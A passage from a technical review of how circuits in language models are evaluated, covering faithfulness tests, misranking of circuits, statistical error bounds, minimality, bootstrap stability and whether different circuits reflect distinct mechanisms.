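Very small circuits can therefore do well when researchers restore their clean activations. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, restored attention heads of GPT-2 Small on corrupted IOI prompts and measured the fraction of the gap between the corrupted and clean logit differences that this recovered, clipped to between 0 and 1 on each prompt. Restoring three name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, recovered 0.964 of the gap, and restoring a circuit of 13 heads recovered 0.972. The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found recovered 87% in their standard test. The formulas differ, so the figures aren't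 directly comparable, but the restoring test does seem much less demanding. The name movers' clean activations already include the effects of the heads that detect the repeated name, so those heads don't need to be restored separately.

Either kind of run can also target the components outside the circuit, which gives four tests in all.

| Prompt | Intervention | Expected result for a good circuit |
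|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate everything outside the circuit | The behaviour survives |
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The behaviour returns |
| Corrupted | Restore everything outside the circuit | The behaviour stays absent |

Ablating the circuit itself is a useful addition to the standard test. Faithfulness measures how much performance a circuit can support, but *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) notes that it doesn't measure how much the intact model depends on the circuit, since other components may compensate when the circuit is ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls the score for this second test completeness. It is 0 if ablating the circuit does as much damage as ablating the whole model. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

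The two tests can give different results. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) kept selected attention heads of Llama models and set the others to zero. In Llama-3B, keeping only a comparison set labelled "near-zero" preserved more of the model's accuracy on several languages than keeping only the proposed circuit, yet removing that set did far less damage than removing the circuit. According to the paper, zeroing the remaining heads may remove interference, or the model may have redundant heads. A researcher who ran only the standard test could have chosen the wrong set.

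A stricter method, causal scrubbing, tests the explanation attached to each node as well as the subgraph. For example, to test the claim that a head only detects whether a number is even, it swaps in the head's activation from a different even number. If the claim is right, the output should not change. The full method treats every path through the network separately, which is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found even one of the method's conditions much harder to satisfy than a test with mean ablation. It used mean ablation instead, and also checked that ablating the circuit destroyed performance.

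### The IOI circuit under other tests

The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported comes from one version of the standard test. They ablated whole heads by replacing them with averages over prompts with three unrelated names. They kept each circuit head only at the token positions where the circuit uses it, then divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's.

In 2024, Miller and colleagues changed these choices and left the circuit as it was.

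| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher; the median is well above 100% with specified positions |
| Use corrupted activations instead of means | Lower; statistically significant for nodes but not for edges |
| Ignore positions, so that the circuit's components stay intact throughout the sentence | Lower |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |
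| Average over more prompts to get the means | Higher |

The change from nodes to edges matters most, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges. Ablating nodes keeps every edge between the remaining heads, including edges outside the circuit. Ablating edges removes those outside the circuit too. This raised the score, so on balance the extra edges must have been lowering the logit difference. The 87% therefore describes a larger subgraph than the one Wang and colleagues proposed.

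Corrupted activations probably lower the score by spoofing, because they insert names that would mostly cancel out in an average over many prompts. This would also explain why the score rises with the number of prompts in the average, since an average over only a few still contains traces of their names.

The lower score without specified positions is less intuitive, because this version of the test ablates less. Each head in the circuit is also active at positions where Wang and colleagues had not included it, and this activity seems to work against the right answer. In the Docstring circuit, by contrast, restricting components to their specified positions lowered the score considerably. Miller and colleagues infer that this circuit does significant computation outside those positions.

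Even the order of the names affected the circuit's score, which was higher on sentences that begin "When John and Mary" and continue with "John" than on those that begin "When Mary and John".

### Averages, overshoot and spread

When the full model is almost undecided on some prompts, averaging the logit differences before dividing them can give a different result from averaging each prompt's percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on three prompts are 4, 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3, 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 7/8.1, or 86%. The percentages for each prompt are 75%, 75% and 1,000%, which average 383% because of the third prompt, where neither logit difference is large. Asiaee limits each prompt's percentage to between 0 and 100% before averaging, which would give 83% here.

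Dividing the averages is more stable, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* does this in its normalised score. But a ratio of averages doesn't show whether the circuit matches the model on individual prompts, and the IOI circuit often doesn't match it. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts could span up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Those few probably come from tiny denominators, as in the example. The wide spread in the middle half is more troubling, because outliers barely affect it. A circuit can reach a good average by overshooting on some prompts and falling short on others, which suggests that something outside the circuit adjusts the output from prompt to prompt. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average.

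A score above 100% is also a problem, and a circuit that scores 120% describes the model as inaccurately as one that scores 80%. Either the circuit lacks components that oppose the right answer, or the replacement values push towards that answer.

Measured faithfulness also depends on the test in a larger model. An earlier study looked for the components that Pythia-2.8B uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Miller and colleagues tested these components using either mean activations or corrupted activations as replacements, and accuracy differed dramatically between the two. With corrupted activations, the circuit was right 0% of the time, no better than the model with everything ablated. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The circuit did worse because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so the replacement activations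 supply a wrong answer. This result doesn't refute the earlier study's claim, which was about where the model recalls the fact, not about the complete circuit.

Miller and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier circuit studies, no two of which had used the same combination of choices. They advise testing a circuit at the level of detail used to specify it, with edges if it is a set of edges and at particular positions if it names them. They see no generally correct answer for the other choices, so a score has to come with a description of the test.

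### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Researchers use faithfulness both to describe circuits and to choose between them. In October 2026, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* examined how often that choice goes wrong. It compared pairs of circuits of the same size for the same task, so neither circuit had the advantage of keeping more of the model.

Each circuit gets two scores. The first is validation faithfulness, based on KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts, with corrupted activations, means or zeros as the replacement:

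$$F_a(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_M \parallel p_{S,a})\big]$$

Here $S$ is the circuit, $a$ is the type of replacement, and $p_M$ and $p_{S,a}$ are the output distributions of the full model and the circuit. A higher $F_a$ is better. The second score, $Q$, is the share of answers on 100 other prompts where the circuit agrees with the full model, even when the full model is wrong. On Greater-Than, $Q$ is instead the share of valid years. $Q$ always uses corrupted activations, whatever the validation score uses. The study counts a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with the lower $Q$ has the higher $F_a$.

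The first experiment used a known circuit instead of searching for one. The researchers swapped some of its components for the same number from outside it and compared the resulting variants. They did this for four tasks in pretrained models (IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and three-letter acronym completion) and for ten InterpBench models. With corrupted activations, misranking occurred on all fourteen tasks, and it affected 4.4–7.8% of the pairs of variants on the pretrained tasks. On Greater-Than, using zeros instead of corrupted activations in the validation score raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%.

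The second experiment compared circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge version of Subnetwork Probing. Each method ran 30 times per task, and the researchers cut every result to the size of the published circuit. The table gives results for the four pretrained tasks. A loss is the difference in $Q$ between the two circuits, in percentage points. The last row is calculated from the study's counts.

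| | Corrupted activations | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misranked pairs | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Average loss in misranked pairs | 1.39 | 2.28 | 5.55 |
| Median loss in misranked pairs | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Pairs misranked with a loss of 5 points or more, as a share of all pairs | 0.7% | 2.6% | 9.5% |

If faithfulness carried no information about $Q$, it would misrank about half of the pairs that aren't tied, and the 41.2% misranked under zero ablation is not far from that. With corrupted activations, other measures still misranked pairs, at rates of 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for probability difference. On the InterpBench models, the rates for KL divergence were lower, at 8.7%, 12.0% and 28.9%.

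The study attributes part of this to what it calls context distortion, in which the circuit's components compute under different conditions than in the intact model because some of their inputs have been replaced. A circuit that tolerates the replacements may therefore score better than one that contributes more to the behaviour in the intact model but fails when one of its inputs changes.

For example, suppose a model's output is $zb + 0.5z$, where the signal $z$ is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a background signal $b$ is 1 on every prompt. The full model outputs 1.5 on the clean prompt. One circuit keeps the path for the first term and another keeps the path for the second, and neither includes $b$. If ablated activations are replaced with their values from the corrupted prompt, $b$ stays at 1, so the first circuit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.5. If they are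 replaced with zeros, $b$ becomes 0, so the first circuit outputs 0 and the second still outputs 0.5. Changing the ablation method therefore reverses which circuit has the higher output, although the circuits are the same. Restoring $b$ to 1 would bring back the original order.

The researchers tried this kind of repair on 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and had a loss of at least 0.5 points. For each pair, they selected random groups of edges outside the circuits, gave those edges their values from the intact model, and recalculated the faithfulness scores. They tried up to 50 selections per pair, ten at each of five sizes. For 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection gave the better circuit the higher score on the validation prompts and again on the held-out prompts. For 60 pairs, a selection of the smallest size was enough, typically the 17 edges into a single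 component.

### How much the misranking results establish

The comparison between replacements shows that rankings under one replacement transfer imperfectly to another, but not that corrupted activations are the most trustworthy replacement. $Q$ is itself a masked run with corrupted activations, so validation scores that use corrupted activations share its kind of replacement, while those that use means or zeros do not. Some of the rise from 18.0% to 41.2% would be expected from that mismatch alone. If the researchers had measured agreement with zeros, the zero condition might have come out best.

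The same point limits what we can conclude from the 18.0%. Both scores in that condition come from the same kind of altered context, so a difference in the type of replacement can't explain the disagreement. But KL divergence covers the whole distribution, whereas agreement depends only on the answer. A circuit that lowers the logit difference from 3.4 to 0.2 still gives the right name but has a large divergence, while a small change can flip the answer on a prompt where the model is nearly undecided. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* acknowledges this difference and asks whether it leads to bad choices in practice.

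With corrupted activations, most of the bad choices lead to only a small loss. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three different replacements each, so on a task with one answer per prompt, the median loss of 0.67 points amounts to two answers out of 300. Another hundred prompts could well reverse such a gap, leaving it unclear which circuit was better. EAP-IG had the highest misranking rate, with 24.4% of its pairs misranked, but the average loss was only 1.1 points. On IOI its circuits agreed with the model on 98% of answers on average, so they often performed about equally well.

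Large losses do occur, mainly under zero ablation. In the experiment without a search, about two thirds of the pairs that zero ablation misranked on the pretrained tasks had losses of at least 5 points. On one InterpBench model, damaged variants scored better than the correct circuit in 72% of comparisons under zero ablation, although their agreement with the model's answers was 61 points lower on average. But InterpBench is a hard case for zero ablation because components outside its circuits can supply constants.

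The repairs are good evidence that rankings depend on context, but 96 out of 100 overstates how specific the effect is. If a random selection had an even chance of reversing a pair's order, at least one of ten independent selections would do so 99.9% of the time. The study had no matched random controls. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often restored signals turn a right order into a wrong one. The confirmation on held-out prompts rules out a fluke of the validation prompts, but not the possibility that random selections would often work too. As in the restoring test, restored signals may also supply information that the circuit would not have computed itself. The study presents the repair as a diagnostic, not a new score.

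A higher $Q$ does not mean that a circuit is the right mechanism, since two different subgraphs can give the same answers. The study shows that a small lead in faithfulness is a poor reason to choose one circuit over another of the same size. A better reason is a lead that holds under more than one replacement and also appears in the circuits' answers.

### Error bounds when many circuits are tried

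Every faithfulness score is an estimate from a limited number of prompts. Trying many circuits and keeping the one with the best score makes the estimate too high, because that score is partly due to chance in which prompts were used. Checking the score as results come in and stopping when it looks good has a similar effect. Asiaee adapts statistical bounds to both situations.

The simplest bound applies to any score that lies between 0 and 1 on each prompt. If the researcher fixes the number of prompts $n$ in advance and draws them independently, the true average lies within

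$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 100 prompts and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.14. To cover $K$ circuits at once, the researcher replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/K$, which is known as the Bonferroni correction. For 120 circuits, the number that four methods with 30 runs each would produce, the margin grows to 0.21. The cost of the correction is moderate because $K$ appears inside a logarithm. A margin of 0.05 takes 738 prompts for one circuit and 1,696 for 120.

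A confidence sequence allows repeated checks, which this bound does not. It gives an interval after every prompt, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ all of the intervals contain the true average. One can be built by splitting $\delta$ across all possible stopping points, with $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$ going to the check after $n$ prompts, so that the shares add up to $\delta$. After 2,000 prompts the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a single check.

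Asiaee gets much narrower intervals from a method based on betting. For every possible average $m$, imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on whether the next score $Y_t$ will be above or below $m$. After $n$ prompts the capital is

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\big)$$

where the size and direction of the bet, $\lambda_t$, depend only on earlier scores. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The method therefore discards $m$ when the capital reaches that level, which is 20 for $\delta = 0.05$. If the scores vary little, bets against a wrong value win quickly. On the IOI circuits the margin after 2,000 prompts was about 0.005. Establishing that the 13-head circuit recovered at least 0.90 took 102 prompts, compared with 1,875 for the simpler sequence.

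To compare two circuits, it helps to run both on the same prompts and bound the average difference, because the effect of prompts that are hard for both cancels out. In one of Asiaee's tests, on compressed versions of a network that classifies handwritten digits, the estimated difference between two methods was −0.033. The simpler margin of 0.067 is too wide to determine the sign of that difference, but the betting margin of 0.016 is narrow enough to show that it is negative.

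These bounds cover only sampling error. The three-head IOI circuit also passed 0.90, after 110 prompts, but this shows only that restoring the heads brings back the logit difference, which is an easy test. The bounds also require scores between 0 and 1. A share of the logit difference has no upper limit, so the researcher has to clip it, and a circuit that scores 200% on every prompt then looks perfect. Measuring agreement with the model's answers avoids this problem because agreement is already between 0 and 1. If the circuit must match the logit difference, the researcher can instead bound the score's distance from 100%, so that overshooting counts as an error. Asiaee notes that no bound can establish whether the chosen measure captures the mechanism.

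### What to report

A faithfulness score is interpretable if the report of it covers these points:

- Replacement: whether the test ablates everything outside the circuit or restores the circuit, and what it uses as replacements. For means, give the set of prompts and its size. A second replacement is a cheap check. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its main experiments with means after using zeros. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests its method for finding backup heads, which take over when others fail, under four replacements, and its AUC on IOI stays between 0.941 and 0.974.
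- Granularity: whether the test ablates nodes or edges, and whether the circuit is specified in the same way.
- Positions: whether components stay intact throughout the prompt or only at specified tokens.
- Metric: the formula, its zero point, and whether averaging comes before or after division. Give scores above 100% as they are, without clipping them silently.
- Spread: the range of scores over individual prompts and over prompt formats, with the worst cases.
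- Uncertainty: an interval for the score, the number of prompts, and the number of circuits tried. If the researcher chose the best of many, either correct the interval for that number or score the winner again on fresh prompts.

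## Testing whether the subgraph is minimal, stable and unique

A circuit that reproduces the behaviour may still contain unnecessary edges. A new sample of prompts might have produced a different circuit, and other circuits in the same model might work equally well. A faithfulness score doesn't rule out any of these possibilities, so each needs its own test.

### Three meanings of "minimal"

A researcher who calls a circuit minimal could be making any of three claims:

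1. No single edge can go: removing any one edge makes the circuit unfaithful.
2. No smaller faithful subset exists inside the circuit, so removing several edges together always makes it unfaithful too.
3. No smaller faithful circuit exists anywhere in the model.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) calls these local, subset and cardinal minimality. Cardinal minimality implies subset minimality, which implies local minimality. All three need a yes-or-no definition of "faithful", such as a KL divergence below some limit, and a circuit can be minimal under one limit but not another.

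Their example is a model with two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. The model XORs the components' outputs, so two equal outputs cancel. Component $v_1$ outputs $x_2$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ both output $x_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ both output $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and $v_6$ always outputs 0. The two matching pairs cancel and $v_6$ has no effect, so the model outputs $x_2$.

- The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ meets only the first definition. Removing any one component changes the output, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does not.
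- The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ meets the second. It outputs $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$, and neither component can do this alone.
- The circuit $\{v_1\}$ meets the third.

On this model, a search that removes one component at a time can drop $v_6$, but removing any one of the others changes the output, so it stops with five components when one would be enough.

Language models contain cancelling components too, such as the heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the logit of the correct name. Suppose a circuit matches the model's logit difference exactly and includes two edges that contribute +1 and −1. Removing either edge shifts the logit difference by 1, but removing both leaves it unchanged. If adding edges to a faithful circuit never made it unfaithful, showing that no single edge can be removed would also show that no group of edges can be removed. Edges that oppose the right answer violate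 that condition.

### What each claim costs to check

The number of masks to test grows very differently for the three claims. The last column is for a 13-edge circuit in GPT-2 Small.

| Claim | Masks to test for $k$ edges | With 13 edges |
|---|---|---|
| No single edge can go | $k$ | 13 |
| No smaller faithful subset inside | $2^k$ | 8,192 |
| No smaller faithful circuit anywhere | Every set of fewer than $k$ edges in the model | About $3 \times 10^{45}$ |

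Skipping sets with no path from the embedding to the output would reduce the last figure, but would still leave far too many sets to test. Testing every subset to check the second claim is also infeasible for most published circuits, since a circuit with 400 edges has about $10^{120}$ subsets.

Finding a minimal circuit takes more tests than checking whether a given circuit is minimal. One pass through the edges may not be enough for local minimality, because an edge that the circuit needed at first can become removable later. Hadad and colleagues therefore repeat the pass until no edge can be removed. The number of tests can grow with the square of the number of edges, reaching around a billion for GPT-2 Small. A binary search takes only about 15 tests but gives a much weaker guarantee, that at least one edge in the circuit is indispensable.

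Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, who introduced that weaker guarantee, analyzed the computational complexity of circuit discovery in a 2025 paper. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves a related result about input features instead of edges. Deciding whether some set of at most $k$ features fixes a multilayer perceptron's answer, whatever values the other features take, is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. This makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably harder. Even checking one given set is coNP-complete, because the check covers every possible value of the other features. Checking one circuit on a fixed list of prompts is easy by comparison, so the difficulty in circuit discovery comes from the number of candidate circuits.

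Testing a circuit on a fixed list of prompts doesn't guarantee how it will behave on other inputs. Hadad and colleagues join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input, then use verification software to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every input in a small region. They did this for image models, where tiny changes to the input were enough to make circuits found by sampling unfaithful.

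### Statistical tests on six published circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits that other researchers had used as benchmarks.

**Preserved behaviour.** If the circuit does the task as well as the model, each should outperform the other on about half the prompts. The circuit fails if the data show that it outperforms the model on less than 40% or more than 60% of prompts.

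The **localisation** test checks whether the circuit performs all of the model's computation for the task. It ablates the circuit and tests whether the remaining model's score on each prompt is statistically independent of the full model's score. Any dependence counts as a failure.

**Minimality.** The test measures the effect of removing edge $e$ from circuit $C$ as

$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\big|\,s(C(x), y) - s(C_{-e}(x), y)\,\big|$$

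where $s$ is the task score and $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without the edge. To find out how large an effect should be, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the change. Repeating this 1,000 to 10,000 times gives the range of effects for edges that are presumably useless. A circuit edge counts as unnecessary if its effect is significantly unlikely to exceed 90% of these, and one unnecessary edge is enough to fail the circuit.

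| Circuit | Preserved behaviour | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Proportion (Tracr) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reverse (Tracr) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, two-layer model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring, four-layer model | Fail | Fail | Reported both ways |
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two synthetic circuits pass every test, but none of the circuits from trained models passes them all. The paper's main results list Docstring as passing the minimality test, but its appendix says that fewer than half of the circuit's edges differ significantly from random ones and that the circuit is not minimal.

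The preserved-behaviour test is strict, because a circuit that is slightly but consistently worse than the model will fail. The IOI circuit came closest to passing, outperforming the model on 24% of prompts, compared with 3% for the induction circuit. The localisation test can be too lenient, because a circuit passes if the test finds no dependence, which is more likely when there is little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their test misses a real dependence. The induction circuit had an advantage on minimality, because ACDC had already pruned it edge by edge using zeros, the same replacement as in the test.

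Shi and colleagues tested how many edges each circuit could lose by removing them one after another, starting with those that had the smallest effects. The Greater-Than circuit stayed as faithful after losing about half of its edges, and the IOI circuit after losing about 20%. ACDC missed most of the published Greater-Than edges, but some of those omissions may therefore be correct. On IOI, faithfulness rose and fell as edges were removed, as expected for a circuit that includes heads with opposing effects.

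Both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, even though a fifth of one and half of the other were unnecessary. Beating random circuits is therefore not evidence that a circuit is minimal.

Removing the circuit also did more damage, on every task, than removing an equally large random circuit from the rest of the model. But on IOI and Greater-Than, ablating only the circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model when activations were replaced with corrupted ones, though not when they were replaced with zeros. This may be because cutting the circuit leaves some opposing components with their clean signals, which push the answer below the level of a fully corrupted run. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not a sufficient measure of a circuit's quality.

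### Training a model to have a smaller circuit

Checking every subset of a circuit's edges is practical only when the circuit has about a dozen edges, and ordinary searches rarely find circuits that small. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) changes the model so that a smaller circuit is enough to produce the behaviour.

The original weights stay fixed. The method adds a low-rank adapter, a small set of trainable weights that modifies the existing ones, and repeats the following steps:

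1. Score the remaining edges with a version of EAP-IG and remove the lowest-scoring 30%.
2. Train the adapter until the circuit's output distribution is close to the original model's. Removed edges carry corrupted activations.
3. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task has fallen by no more than 0.05, both for the circuit and for the adapted model with all its edges, and if the adapted model predicts other text almost as well as before. Otherwise undo the cut and try one half as large.

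Senthil Kumar applied this to IOI, subject–verb agreement, induction and Docstring in eight models with up to four billion parameters, running each combination of task and model three times. The graph gives each attention layer a single input, so GPT-2 Small has 2,041 edges instead of 32,491. The condensed circuits were smaller than EAP-IG circuits from the unmodified models in 30 of 32 combinations, by an average factor of 8.1. The same search without the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 of 32, so most of the reduction comes from changing the model rather than from a better search.

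Nineteen runs produced circuits of 13 edges or fewer, and Senthil Kumar tested every subset of each. Eleven circuits had no smaller faithful subset and so met the second definition of minimality. These were all six induction circuits, three of the six Docstring circuits and two of the seven IOI circuits. No agreement circuit was small enough to test. Of the eight circuits that failed, seven had one to three unnecessary edges, and the other had 12 edges when three were enough.

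Larger circuits often fail even the first definition. On every task, the median share of edges that lowered accuracy by at least 0.05 when removed alone was 15% or less. Among circuits with up to eight edges, it was 100%. The low shares are partly due to the cut-off. If each of 500 edges contributes 0.002 to accuracy, removing any one of them has an effect below the cut-off, but they can't all be removed. Edges also depend on one another. Senthil Kumar removed each pair of edges in turn in 48 of the circuits, and every circuit had at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects.

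In another check, he removed the whole circuit from the adapted model and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random edges. The table gives median accuracy.

| Task | Nothing removed | Circuit removed | Random edges removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Induction | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | About 0.05 |
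| Docstring | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.25 |

Accuracy can fall below chance because the removed edges carry activations from a prompt with a different correct answer. A stricter control replaces each circuit head that feeds the output with another head from the same layer. This reduced 30 of 32 circuits to chance accuracy or below, so the particular heads matter.

All of these checks concern the adapted model, so even a proof that a condensed circuit is minimal would not show that the original model relies on so few edges. The two models are similar in some respects. The circuits gave the original model's answer on a median 96.5% of test prompts, and EAP-IG had usually ranked their edges highly before any training. But the adapted model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was a median 9% higher on Wikipedia articles. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the condensed circuit contained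 only 17 of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found, while an equally accurate circuit from the unmodified model contained 25. Senthil Kumar therefore describes the condensed circuit as a sufficient part of the published mechanism.

The subset checks also don't establish the third kind of minimality. When Senthil Kumar trained the mask and the adapter together instead of in rounds, the circuit for IOI in GPT-2 Small had five edges, compared with 58 from the main method. However, the joint method found no acceptable circuit in 20 of 32 combinations. Each method trains a different adapter, so the two circuits belong to different models, and the size of the smallest circuit depends on how the model was adapted.

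The results also depend on using corrupted activations for the removed edges. When average activations were used instead, a 64-edge Docstring circuit in one model and a 512-edge circuit in another scored 0.00, while a 512-edge circuit in a third model still scored 0.92. Circuits from unmodified models were similarly sensitive when the test removed a comparable share of edges. Senthil Kumar warns that the edge counts do not mean the circuits would work with all other activity set to zero.

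### Whether another sample gives the same circuit

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample and ask how much it varies. When they computed exact scores for single edges in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean, so an edge's importance depends heavily on the prompt. With EAP scores, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

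Averaging removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. An error of that size makes no difference to an edge far above the threshold, but it can easily move one near the threshold into or out of the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues measured the effect on whole circuits by drawing 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and rerunning the search on each. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

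The average was 0.561 across three tasks and three models, so two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 edges. The average was 0.790 for new datasets from the same source and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, although the latter excludes subject–verb agreement. Circuits in the two Llama models, which have about a billion parameters each, varied more than those in GPT-2 Small.

Changing the method could have an even larger effect. On IOI in one Llama model, the circuit from one variant of EAP-IG had a Jaccard index of only 0.071 with the most typical circuit. But these circuits were small, with nine and six edges, and they shared one edge. Both also disagreed with the full model on more than two thirds of the prompts. The bootstrap circuits were not very faithful either, with an average disagreement of 44%. These results are strong evidence that small, unfaithful circuits are unstable,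 but weaker evidence that the same is true of circuits with several hundred edges that pass a faithfulness test.

A low Jaccard index can also come from a difference in size. A 50-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 100-edge one has an index of 0.5. Senthil Kumar therefore also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit's edges that the larger one includes. Repeated training runs on IOI gave circuits with a median Jaccard index of 0.53 but a median containment of 0.93, so the circuits differed mainly in how many edges they included.

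Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They also stress that instability does not prove a model has several valid circuits, because noise in the scores could cause the same variation even if there were only one.

### One mechanism or several

When two searches return different sets of edges, the model might use a different mechanism in each case, or the edge sets might be interchangeable descriptions of the same mechanism.

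Bayat Makou and colleagues found evidence for the second reading. The models they studied had to copy a sequence, predicting D after seeing A B C D and later A B C. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and got 75 circuits.

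The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. Edges found in only one band also helped on the others, which is evidence against specialisation. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping experiments showed that internal activations were also interchangeable between bands. Much of the variation came from the search, since circuits also differed between repeated searches within a band.

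This negative result could mean that the tests are too weak, so the researchers tried them on small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Direct ablations had already shown that the two rules used different components, and the tests detected the difference. On the copying task, the tests could still miss accuracy advantages below about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. They also did not cover specialisation by token position or by features inside a component.

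The result also depends on whether the test is run on nodes or edges. Keeping all the outgoing edges of every circuit node, instead of only the edges that ACDC selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In Miller and colleagues' tests on IOI, the extra edges had the opposite effect.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports circuits for the same task that are all sparse and faithful but barely overlap, and finds that even a three-edge explanation of IOI contains no indispensable component. A shared core cannot explain circuits with almost no edges in common. These are more like the $\max(a, b)$ example, in which either of two components is enough. The paper describes a space of "functionally equivalent, competing mechanisms", so each circuit may be causally relevant, but none is the only one.

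The best evidence for different mechanisms comes from larger changes to the prompts. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the complexity or the subject matter, for example by using three people instead of two in an IOI sentence. For each variant, they found a circuit with EAP-IG, kept 5% of the edges and tested it on the other variants. In entity binding, one of the tasks, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. The table counts pairs of variants across three models.

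| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the clearest sign of separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is ambiguous, because one variant may need everything the other needs and more. Rai and colleagues count a transfer as failed if the drop exceeds the noise from resampling the test prompts. This threshold does not account for variation between two searches on the same variant, which could be large, judging by the bootstrap results.

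Rai and colleagues also show that one faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1 8B, their arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and their entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the circuits found on each task alone. Of the mixed-task circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic one, 55% only in the entity-binding one and 2% in neither. A circuit found on a single task could also combine mechanisms without anyone noticing, so they propose grouping prompts with similar edge scores before searching for circuits.

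The two sets of results are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the tokens but kept the structure of the task, while Rai and colleagues changed the structure. On sequence completion, the task most like copying, Rai and colleagues also found that every circuit transferred both ways. Testing whether each circuit works on the other's prompts distinguishes interchangeable descriptions from different mechanisms. The overlap between edge sets would not have done so, since the median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all.

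### Controls to run

Several controls make it easier to judge whether a subgraph is minimal, stable or unique. Shi and colleagues released their tests as a software package, *circuitry*, and CircuitKIT (2026) includes several such controls.

- Compare the circuit with random subgraphs of equal size, built from complete paths between the embedding and the output. Random edges that connect to nothing are too easy to beat. Larger random subgraphs make the comparison harder.
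- Remove the circuit from the intact model, and separately remove equally many random edges from outside it. Repeat this with a second kind of replacement, since corrupted activations can push performance below that of a fully ablated model.
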